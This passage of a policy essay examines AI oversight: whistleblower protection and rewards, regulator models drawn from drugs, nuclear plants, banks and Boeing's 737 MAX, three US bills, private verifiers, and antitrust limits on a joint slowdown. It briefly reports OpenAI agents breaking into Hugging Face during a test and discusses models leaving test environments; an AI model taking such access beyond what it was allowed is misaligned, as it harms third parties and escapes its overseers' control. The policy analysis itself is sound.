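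A harder case arose three weeks later, on 1 October, when OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026)). Its president had signed the White House accord two days earlier. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI answered that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

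Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an openly sympathetic opinion article by Karl Koch and two co-authors. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

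Whoever is right, no American law in the tables above names a private evaluator such as METR as a recipient of protected reports. Employees will talk to outside evaluators more often as developers hire the auditors that the accord and the Illinois act call for. An employee who answers an auditor's question frankly could lose her job, and her best hope of protection would be to show that she had also told a superior or an official. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors and evaluators to the list of recipients.

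Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning whatever channel the worker uses. That is attractive in most industries, because few employees read the statute before they speak. But at an AI developer, it would also protect a well-meaning person who published a method for getting a model to help build a biological weapon. The European rule, which protects public disclosure mainly as a last resort, seems to suit AI developers better.

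### How large a reward would have to be

If a state paid whistleblowers 30% of fines under its AI act, the highest Dodd-Frank rate, the reward for reporting a first violation would be at most $300,000, because the maximum fine is $1 million. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake. To match that, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million at the 30% rate, or $20 million at the lowest rate, 10%. If the employee thought the report had only a one in five chance of leading to a fine, the fine would have to be about $33 million even at the 30% rate. A state that also copied the Dodd-Frank threshold would pay nothing for a single first violation, because sanctions have to exceed $1 million.

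OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion around the time Kokotajlo left to about $500 billion in October 2025, when a stake like his would have been worth more than $11 million, ignoring dilution. Employees who speak out do not always lose everything, and Kokotajlo ultimately lost nothing. But the employees who know most about a developer's models tend to hold the most shares.

One way to increase whistleblower rewards is to increase the fines they are drawn from. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU pays no rewards, but a tenth of that fine, $60 million, would be a strong incentive to report.

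Existing law provides a larger base for rewards in two situations. A developer that misleads investors about safety can face SEC sanctions, and the Dodd-Frank programme covers tips about both private and listed companies. A developer that sells models to the government by making false claims about their security may fall under the False Claims Act. Brian Markus, who had run cybersecurity at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, accused the company of misrepresenting its security to win federal contracts. It settled for $9 million in 2022, and he received $2.61 million, more than Kokotajlo risked. An AI security engineer might plausibly make a similar complaint.

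Both routes depend on a victim who paid money, and a percentage award requires a sanction. The most valuable AI warning leads a company to fix a fault before anyone is hurt, so there may be no fine to share. A state could instead base the payment on what the employee lost. It could replace several years of salary, and the value of forfeited shares up to a limit, for anyone whose report led an agency to order a significant correction. Illinois could recover these payments from large developers through the administrative charge in its act. The agency would have to judge how much a report contributed, but the SEC already does this when it sets each award between 10% and 30%.

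### Trade secrets, national security and false alarms

Developers object that staff could take valuable secrets and claim to be acting on conscience. Federal law has addressed much of this concern since 2016. A person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability for the disclosure. But this immunity, too, does not cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Congress would have to widen it for the federal bill to work properly. Otherwise, a company that could not fire an employee for her report might still sue her over the documents she attached.

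A stronger objection is that reports could harm national security, because a full account of how a model helps with an attack would also help attackers. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse anyone who leaked classified information or a model's weights. The remaining risk is that an honest report reaches an office that cannot keep it secure. Intelligence staff face the same problem, and the law sends their urgent complaints through an inspector general to congressional committees whose members may read classified information. A similar route for AI staff would need officials with secure systems and enough technical knowledge to understand the reports. Silence can also harm security, since the people these laws are meant to protect include an employee who notices that a foreign government could steal a model's weights.

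Some reports will be false alarms. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, but more than half came from just two people, whose tips an office can quickly learn to set aside. Rewards also discourage worthless reports to some extent, because they are paid only for results. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined what happened after appeals court rulings changed the financial incentives to sue under the False Claims Act in different parts of the country. Stronger incentives brought more suits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the additional suits were not mostly frivolous.

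Mistaken warnings may be a bigger problem in AI than in billing fraud. Two competent researchers can look at the same ambiguous test and disagree about whether it shows a dangerous model, and an official without their training cannot easily tell who is right. A mistaken warning could delay a useful product for months if the official responded by halting the product. It would do much less harm if the official usually began by asking the company for the records and having an independent expert repeat the test.

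## The external regulator: three bills in Congress

An attorney general who receives a worrying report from inside an AI developer can demand records and go to court. But as of early December 2026, no American statute gives any official the job of deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Three bills would create that job in the Commerce Department. The drafters can draw on long experience in other industries, where legislators have tried three different arrangements. A medicine needs approval before anyone may sell it, government inspectors work permanently inside nuclear plants and large banks, and aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking on the government's behalf.

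### Approval before sale

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected.

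In 1960 the FDA gave a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the evidence was weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the FDA's review period. The drug was still not on the American market in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962 Congress ended the rule that let a company sell a drug if the FDA didn't object in time. Since then, a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that its drug is both safe and effective.

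The default determines who benefits when a regulator is slow or short of staff. An overworked FDA let drugs through under the 1938 rule but delays them under the 1962 rule. An AI regulator will probably be overworked for years, so the choice of default may matter as much as the wording of the safety standard.

Drug companies still run and pay for the clinical trials. FDA staff examine the data, inspect some of the trial sites and factories, and aim to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. They have to judge whether the drug does more good than harm to people with a particular disease, which is a fairly clear question.

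An AI model can endanger outsiders before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, whereas a drug that nobody sells can hurt only the volunteers in its trials. A regulator who first saw that model when OpenAI applied to release it would have been too late to prevent the break-in. A developer can also give a model new tools a week after it is approved, while an approved pill stays the same.

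### Inspectors who stay on site

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two per site. They have offices there and can go almost anywhere, and the operator is not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally stay at a plant for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

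Having inspectors on site was not enough at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had suspected a related problem the previous autumn and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown.

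Large banks have far more inspectors. In 2012 the federal bank regulator had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase when traders in London lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the traders' results out of some of its regular reports and that the examiners were slow to notice. The examiners had also overlooked reports that the traders were breaching their risk limits. Inspectors stationed at an AI developer could likewise miss a test that nobody mentioned to them, so they would need their own access to the computer logs.

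People usually attribute such failures to "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The best evidence on inspectors comes from state-chartered American banks, which federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compared the ratings both groups gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. More banks failed in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones.

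The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. They seemed to be lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. Rules against taking industry jobs are sensible, but they may miss the main cause, since an honest inspector can still go easy on a company when the inspector's employer wants it to do well.

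Congress has twice acted on this concern. In 1974 it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory duties to the NRC. In 1996 it ended the duty of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote aviation. All three AI bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow.

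### Aircraft makers that check themselves

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked this way, supervised by an FAA office of roughly 45 people.

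Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor on the outside of the plane indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail, and the FAA engineers responsible did not fully understand the new version. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

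In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane dived into the sea. The same failure led to another crash, near Addis Ababa, in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, although the company's safety case assumed four. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

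The FAA itself also failed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer and assign that employee an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. The FAA may not delegate the most critical new design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots will react, and manufacturers must tell it about any system like MCAS. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA also capped production at 38 planes a month, a limit that is much harder for a company to absorb than a fine. It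 did not raise the cap until October 2025.

AI developers now check themselves with less supervision than Boeing had. The staff who test a model work for the developer, and no agency has to approve them, advise them or protect them from their managers.

### What governments can do now

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It tells a small group of security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days to examine any model that passes the test's threshold before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get access before the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider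 to catch errors. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money.

The administration's current arrangement with developers is formally voluntary, but developers have obvious reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their models and controls their exports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one of the new bills, which would require approval for each release, as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

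The order concentrates on hacking, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force has begun to consider other risks too. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

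The European Union has more legal power over these companies than the US federal government does. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The office can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and seek access to source code. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine a developer that refuses. But it does not approve models in advance, and the act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

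### What the three bills would do

The oldest of the three bills began in June 2026 as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. In November, Trahan released a stronger version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

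Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, as Targeted News Service reported. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
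| Standard | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for a federal licence | No binding federal safety standard |
| How the government can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | No release without approval | Power to block dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Like the 1962 drug law, MONITOR makes developers wait for approval. SAFE resembles nuclear regulation, with resident evaluators and a power to intervene. Of the three bills, FRONTIER leaves the most oversight to private checkers. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, and its powers over the pace of AI development its most important feature.

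SAFE's evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff or the public could use it. This might have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff received an alert and let a test continue. A resident evaluator who saw the alert could have called someone with the power to stop the test. But the model was still being tested, so a rule that applies before "deployment" could miss such a case unless it also covers tests.

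The regulator under SAFE could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The nearest precedent is the FAA's production cap, but planes are much easier to count than capability gains are to measure. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but developers also improve models through better methods that need no extra computing.

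FRONTIER addresses the same danger less directly. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor on its own. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), already covered models that a company keeps to itself, because it defined catastrophic risk to include the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment.

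The bills also differ in the financial consequences developers would face. SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which fits what happened to Hugging Face quite well. A victim with a direct claim does not need a regulator to act first. The July version of FRONTIER instead relied on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A developer that let a required check lapse for four months could be fined up to about $120 million, while the same lapse might cost $1 million in Illinois.

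The politics of state AI laws have shifted quickly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and its allies wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and a floor that states could exceed. All three bills now provide such a floor.

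None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats will control, and they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The sponsors have some Republican sympathy. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

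### Independent verification organizations

MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government approves to test or certify AI models or developers. Their authority comes from doing part of the regulator's job, so their findings can help determine whether a company may proceed, whereas an ordinary auditor gives an opinion and leaves readers to decide what to do about it.

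A federal review can also be broader than the Illinois audit, which will mostly check whether a company kept to its own safety framework. Under FRONTIER's July text, the review covers a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, and measures them against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Company A, the imaginary developer that passed its Illinois audit by promising one easy test, might fail such a review. But without a federal standard, the verifiers would largely decide what "acceptable" means.

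Supporters regard that freedom as the point of the design. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that rules written in advance cannot keep up with AI. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The verifiers could try new methods, and the government could drop any whose certified models later caused harm.

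Europe has used a similar system for medical devices since the 1990s. Governments approve private firms, called notified bodies, to certify products, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker PIP for more than a decade. PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before each announced visit. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. TÜV had not tested the implants and argued that testing them was not its job, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court held it liable for negligence. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but only one every five years.

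Competition made this worse in one respect, since a manufacturer that disliked a strict certifier could go to another. AI verifiers would face the same pressure, and they would have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, counts roughly five frontier developers. A verifier that worked equally for all five would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above the usual 10 or 15% limit for auditors. A verifier that worked equally for two would get half its fees from each.

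FRONTIER's July version would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, which would expose any lack of independence but not fix it. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger remedy, in which the regulator would choose, pay and double-check the verifiers, who would then compete on accuracy. However, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only five companies to examine, direct government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

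### Eighteen months at the current pace

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other duties would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. Developers and officials need time to prepare, and 18 months is fairly quick for a new federal regulator. Even so, Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem.

METR's measurements give a rough idea of what could happen in that time. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 it reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it would double five times in eighteen months, becoming 32 times as long. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so the horizon would reach 864 hours,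 or about five months of full-time work.

The trend may not hold, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to how long it can work. But even if the doubling time rose back to the seven months METR found in early 2025, task length would still grow about sixfold before most of SAFE applied.

The early emergency power would also be hard to use in practice, because during the first 18 months the Secretary could halt a model but would have no resident evaluators to identify which model needed halting. The best sources of that information would be the voluntary tests under the executive order, incident reports to the states, and whistleblowers. Congress could give evaluators access to the companies from the first day, even before there was a standard for them to apply.

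Sarbanes-Oxley is a precedent for phasing in a law's duties. Chief executives had to begin certifying their companies' accounts within about a month of the act's passage in July 2002, while the larger companies had until late 2004 to report on their internal controls. An AI law could begin with duties that need no new science, such as reporting incidents, having someone watch dangerous tests and keeping logs of them.

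### Staff and standards

The three bills need a competent regulator, and the Commerce Department has only the beginnings of one. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) grew out of the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration created in 2023. The June draft would have written CAISI into law and given it its own funding. Without these, a future Commerce Secretary could shrink or close it.

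If each of five developers had as many resident evaluators as JPMorgan had bank examiners, the regulator would need 325. There were probably only a few hundred independent evaluators of frontier AI in January 2026. Smaller teams might be enough, since a developer has far fewer customers' accounts to examine than a bank, but the government would still have to compete with the verifiers, the Illinois auditors and the developers for the same people.

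Ordinary federal salaries would make recruiting harder. Congress solved this problem for several bank regulators in 1989 by letting them set their own pay scales, and later did the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The regulator could also recruit people for a few years at a time, as long as they did not inspect a former employer. The NRC's seven-year limit shows that frequent turnover can be useful, although the NRC has enough experienced inspectors to train new ones.

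A staff shortage affects the two kinds of bill differently. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a testing requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can test every new model. Under a rule like MONITOR's, which bars release before approval, the same shortage would delay companies' releases. The companies would then have a reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget, as drug makers did in 1992, when they agreed to fund more FDA reviewers through fees in return for faster decisions.

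Money alone will not produce the missing standards. Evaluators can test whether a model finds software flaws, but they have no agreed way to decide from the result whether the model is too dangerous to release. For a drug, the FDA can weigh side effects against the disease in the same patients. An AI model's benefits go to its users, but some of its risks fall on people who don't use it, so setting the threshold for release is a political decision as well as a technical one. A publicly accountable official should make that decision and publish the reasons.

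In the meantime, a regulator could use relative standards. It could require a new model to be no more likely than its predecessor to leave a test environment, or forbid a release until the developer had explained every serious incident during testing. Such rules would miss some dangers and set a low bar for a developer whose previous model was unsafe, but they would at least give evaluators standards to apply in the first year.

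### Who checks the regulator

Legislators can summon a regulator, cut its budget or rewrite its powers. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX obtained about 600,000 pages of records, and most of what the public knows about the FAA's mistakes comes from that investigation and other official inquiries. These inquiries led to the 2020 reforms. But the committee started investigating after the second crash, and legislators rarely spend that much effort on an agency that has not yet failed.

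Courts give developers better protection than they give the public. A company whose model the Secretary blocked could ask a judge to overturn the order as arbitrary or outside the Secretary's legal authority. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so vague wording would make long disputes likely.

People who fear a model the regulator has allowed would have a much weaker case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Officials can therefore expect more lawsuits for blocking a model than for allowing one. Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring a written decision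 on every model and letting state attorneys general challenge those decisions.

Presidents have the most direct control over regulatory agencies. Congress has often tried to limit that control by putting commissions in charge, with members who serve fixed terms and can be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one of the FTC's members, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging wrongdoing. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect that September while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and at the December hearing most of the justices seemed ready to side with the president. Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Designers of an AI regulator would be unwise to rely on a clause that protects its leaders from dismissal.

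The three bills do not protect the regulator from presidential pressure. They give the main powers to the Commerce Department, and a president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary for any reason. A law could provide some protection by requiring the evaluators to send their findings to Congress at the same time as to the Secretary, much as inspectors general do. The Secretary could still overrule the evaluators, but Congress would already have their findings. Preserving state laws also helps, since a president cannot dismiss California's attorney general.

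### Politics, cost and the advantage of size

The power to withhold approval is easy to abuse. In July 2025, the media company Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over a television interview. About three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission approved the company's sale. The commission's chairman denied any connection, and outsiders cannot prove one. An AI developer waiting for a licence under MONITOR would be in a similar position, with billions of dollars depending on a decision by the president's appointees.

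This objection is serious, but it applies more strongly to the present arrangement. The executive order's threshold is classified, there are no public criteria for trusted partners, and a company that feels pressure to cooperate has no formal refusal to challenge in court. A statute could require a decision by a fixed date, written reasons and a quick appeal. SAFE has an advantage over MONITOR here because a Secretary who wants to stop a release has to act openly, whereas an official who controls licences under MONITOR can do a lot of damage just by delaying.

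Delay would hurt developers and their customers far more than fees would. If an AI regulator took ten months over each model, as the FDA aims to for an ordinary drug, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost sevenfold between application and approval, at the current rate measured by METR. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics replied that other countries had also seen a decline, so the law was probably not the only cause. Still, patients who never receive a useful drug are hard to count, and regulators tend to hear less from them than from people a drug has injured.

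A review of about 30 days, like the one under the executive order, would be a much smaller setback, because task length grows by about a fifth in that time. Resident evaluators could shorten the wait further by starting work while the model was still in training, since they would not have to learn about it from an application.

The final objection is that only large companies can afford regulation. At $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads, the 325 evaluators would cost about $160 million a year, or about $32 million per developer. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion, but more than 6% for one with $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models early in the debate, and critics suspected that it wanted to keep competitors out.

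Legislators can deal with much of this by charging in proportion to revenue and exempting small companies. FRONTIER's July sponsors tied its duties to spending on AI research, which they said would let smaller innovators avoid red tape, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. But a small company that trains a model as capable as the leaders' best is just as dangerous to strangers, so above some level of capability it would have to accept the evaluators too, perhaps with the larger companies paying most of the cost.

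The largest developers do not act as if strict rules would benefit them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, was much weaker than FRONTIER. He thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Industry groups also opposed the June draft, as did civil society and labour organisations, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A large company may well want regulation that burdens its competitors, but it has less reason to want a regulator that can stop its own releases.

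## Antitrust: the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI

Antitrust law, known in most countries as competition law, has two roles that conflict in AI. It limits how much power a single company can gain over a market, and it forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, even for a good reason. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the part of SpaceX that used to be xAI) under the rule against such agreements. The companies' leaders had just publicly endorsed a proposal to slow AI development.

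### Limiting private power

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. A company may grow large by selling better products, but it may not gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out its rivals. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government stop mergers that would substantially reduce competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws, and so can private victims, who can recover three times their losses.

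Other checks on AI developers depend on antitrust more than they seem to. A regulator's threat to close a developer is credible only if its customers could switch to another. If one company's models ran the hospitals, the banks and the army, a government would hesitate to suspend them even if an auditor had found serious problems.

Merger control works in advance, because companies must report large deals and normally wait 30 days before completing them. When a company already has a monopoly, a judge can restrict its conduct or break it up, as happened to the telephone company AT&T in 1984. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google was an illegal monopolist in search and chose to restrict its conduct. In September 2025 he forbade exclusive contracts for its search engine and its AI app Gemini and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he did not make it sell its browser. The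 government had filed that case in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

AI developers have mostly taken money from larger companies without merging with them. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The investors received equity or a share of revenue, and some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change supplier, give investors sensitive information about the developer, and reduce rivals' access to computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal.

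Barnett (2026) notes in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy* that American, European and British regulators have opened investigations and considered preemptive action while the market is still young. Merger law has given them few grounds to intervene. British officials decided in March 2025 that they could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft's influence did not amount to control.

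ChatGPT subscribers have also sued. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they alleged that a secret early agreement had let Microsoft restrain OpenAI, its competitor, and that ChatGPT's prices for a given amount of text had reached 100 to 200 times those of rivals. Microsoft replied that any injury to the subscribers was indirect and speculative, according to Amy Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). The judge dismissed the antitrust claim in the autumn of 2026 but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

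There is good evidence that antitrust remedies can work. In 1956 AT&T settled an earlier case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, found that the licences led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but made no difference in telecommunications, which AT&T still dominated. This evidence is less comforting for AI, because a remedy that succeeded in the same way among AI developers would speed up AI progress.

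### More competitors, or a faster race

Whether competition makes a product safer depends largely on who is harmed by a bad one. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor and colleagues, studied a reform that let English patients choose their hospital while the government fixed the prices. Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competitors. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied garages in New York State that test car exhausts. Garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Patients choose a hospital with their own survival at stake, whereas drivers want their cars to pass and the fumes harm other people.

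Competition should reduce the errors that annoy paying users, and it may well make AI models more reliable at work. But it gives a developer much less reason to spend money on preventing a cyberattack against people who aren't its customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a theoretical paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each move faster by skimping on safety, and finds that adding teams can increase the danger.

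The developers' conduct fits the model fairly well. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Such a policy makes a company's caution depend on how close its rivals are.

None of this makes a monopoly desirable. A sole developer could slow down without being overtaken, but nobody could make it do so, and dissatisfied customers and safety researchers would have nowhere else to go. Several developers under the same binding rules would probably be safer than either one developer or an unregulated race. The present case is hard because there are several developers but few binding rules, and the developers propose to supply the rules themselves.

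### Why a good motive is not a defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Because nearly every contract restrains somebody, courts forbid only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, which means that the judge does not ask whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. If two bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, they have broken the law even if the price of bread stays the same, and they cannot defend the agreement by arguing that eating less bread is good for people.

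Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition, which most plaintiffs fail to do. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can then reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

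*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is an obstacle for a company that wants to defend a joint slowdown on safety grounds. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and careless work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. Without deciding whether this was true, the Supreme Court held that even the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. Congress had chosen competition, so anyone who wanted an exception for an industry had to ask Congress.

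The argument for a pact to slow AI is nearly the same as the engineers' argument, with developers in place of engineers and early releases in place of low bids. The Court did accept, however, that professional rules can promote competition. Developers could therefore defend a shared testing method by showing that it helps customers compare models, but they could not defend a shared delay by saying that competition makes them reckless.

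Past agreements among rivals make the rule look less perverse. In 1969 American car makers settled, without admitting wrongdoing, a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced smog. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. If judges let companies justify a slowdown by its benefits, companies like these would soon claim benefits too.

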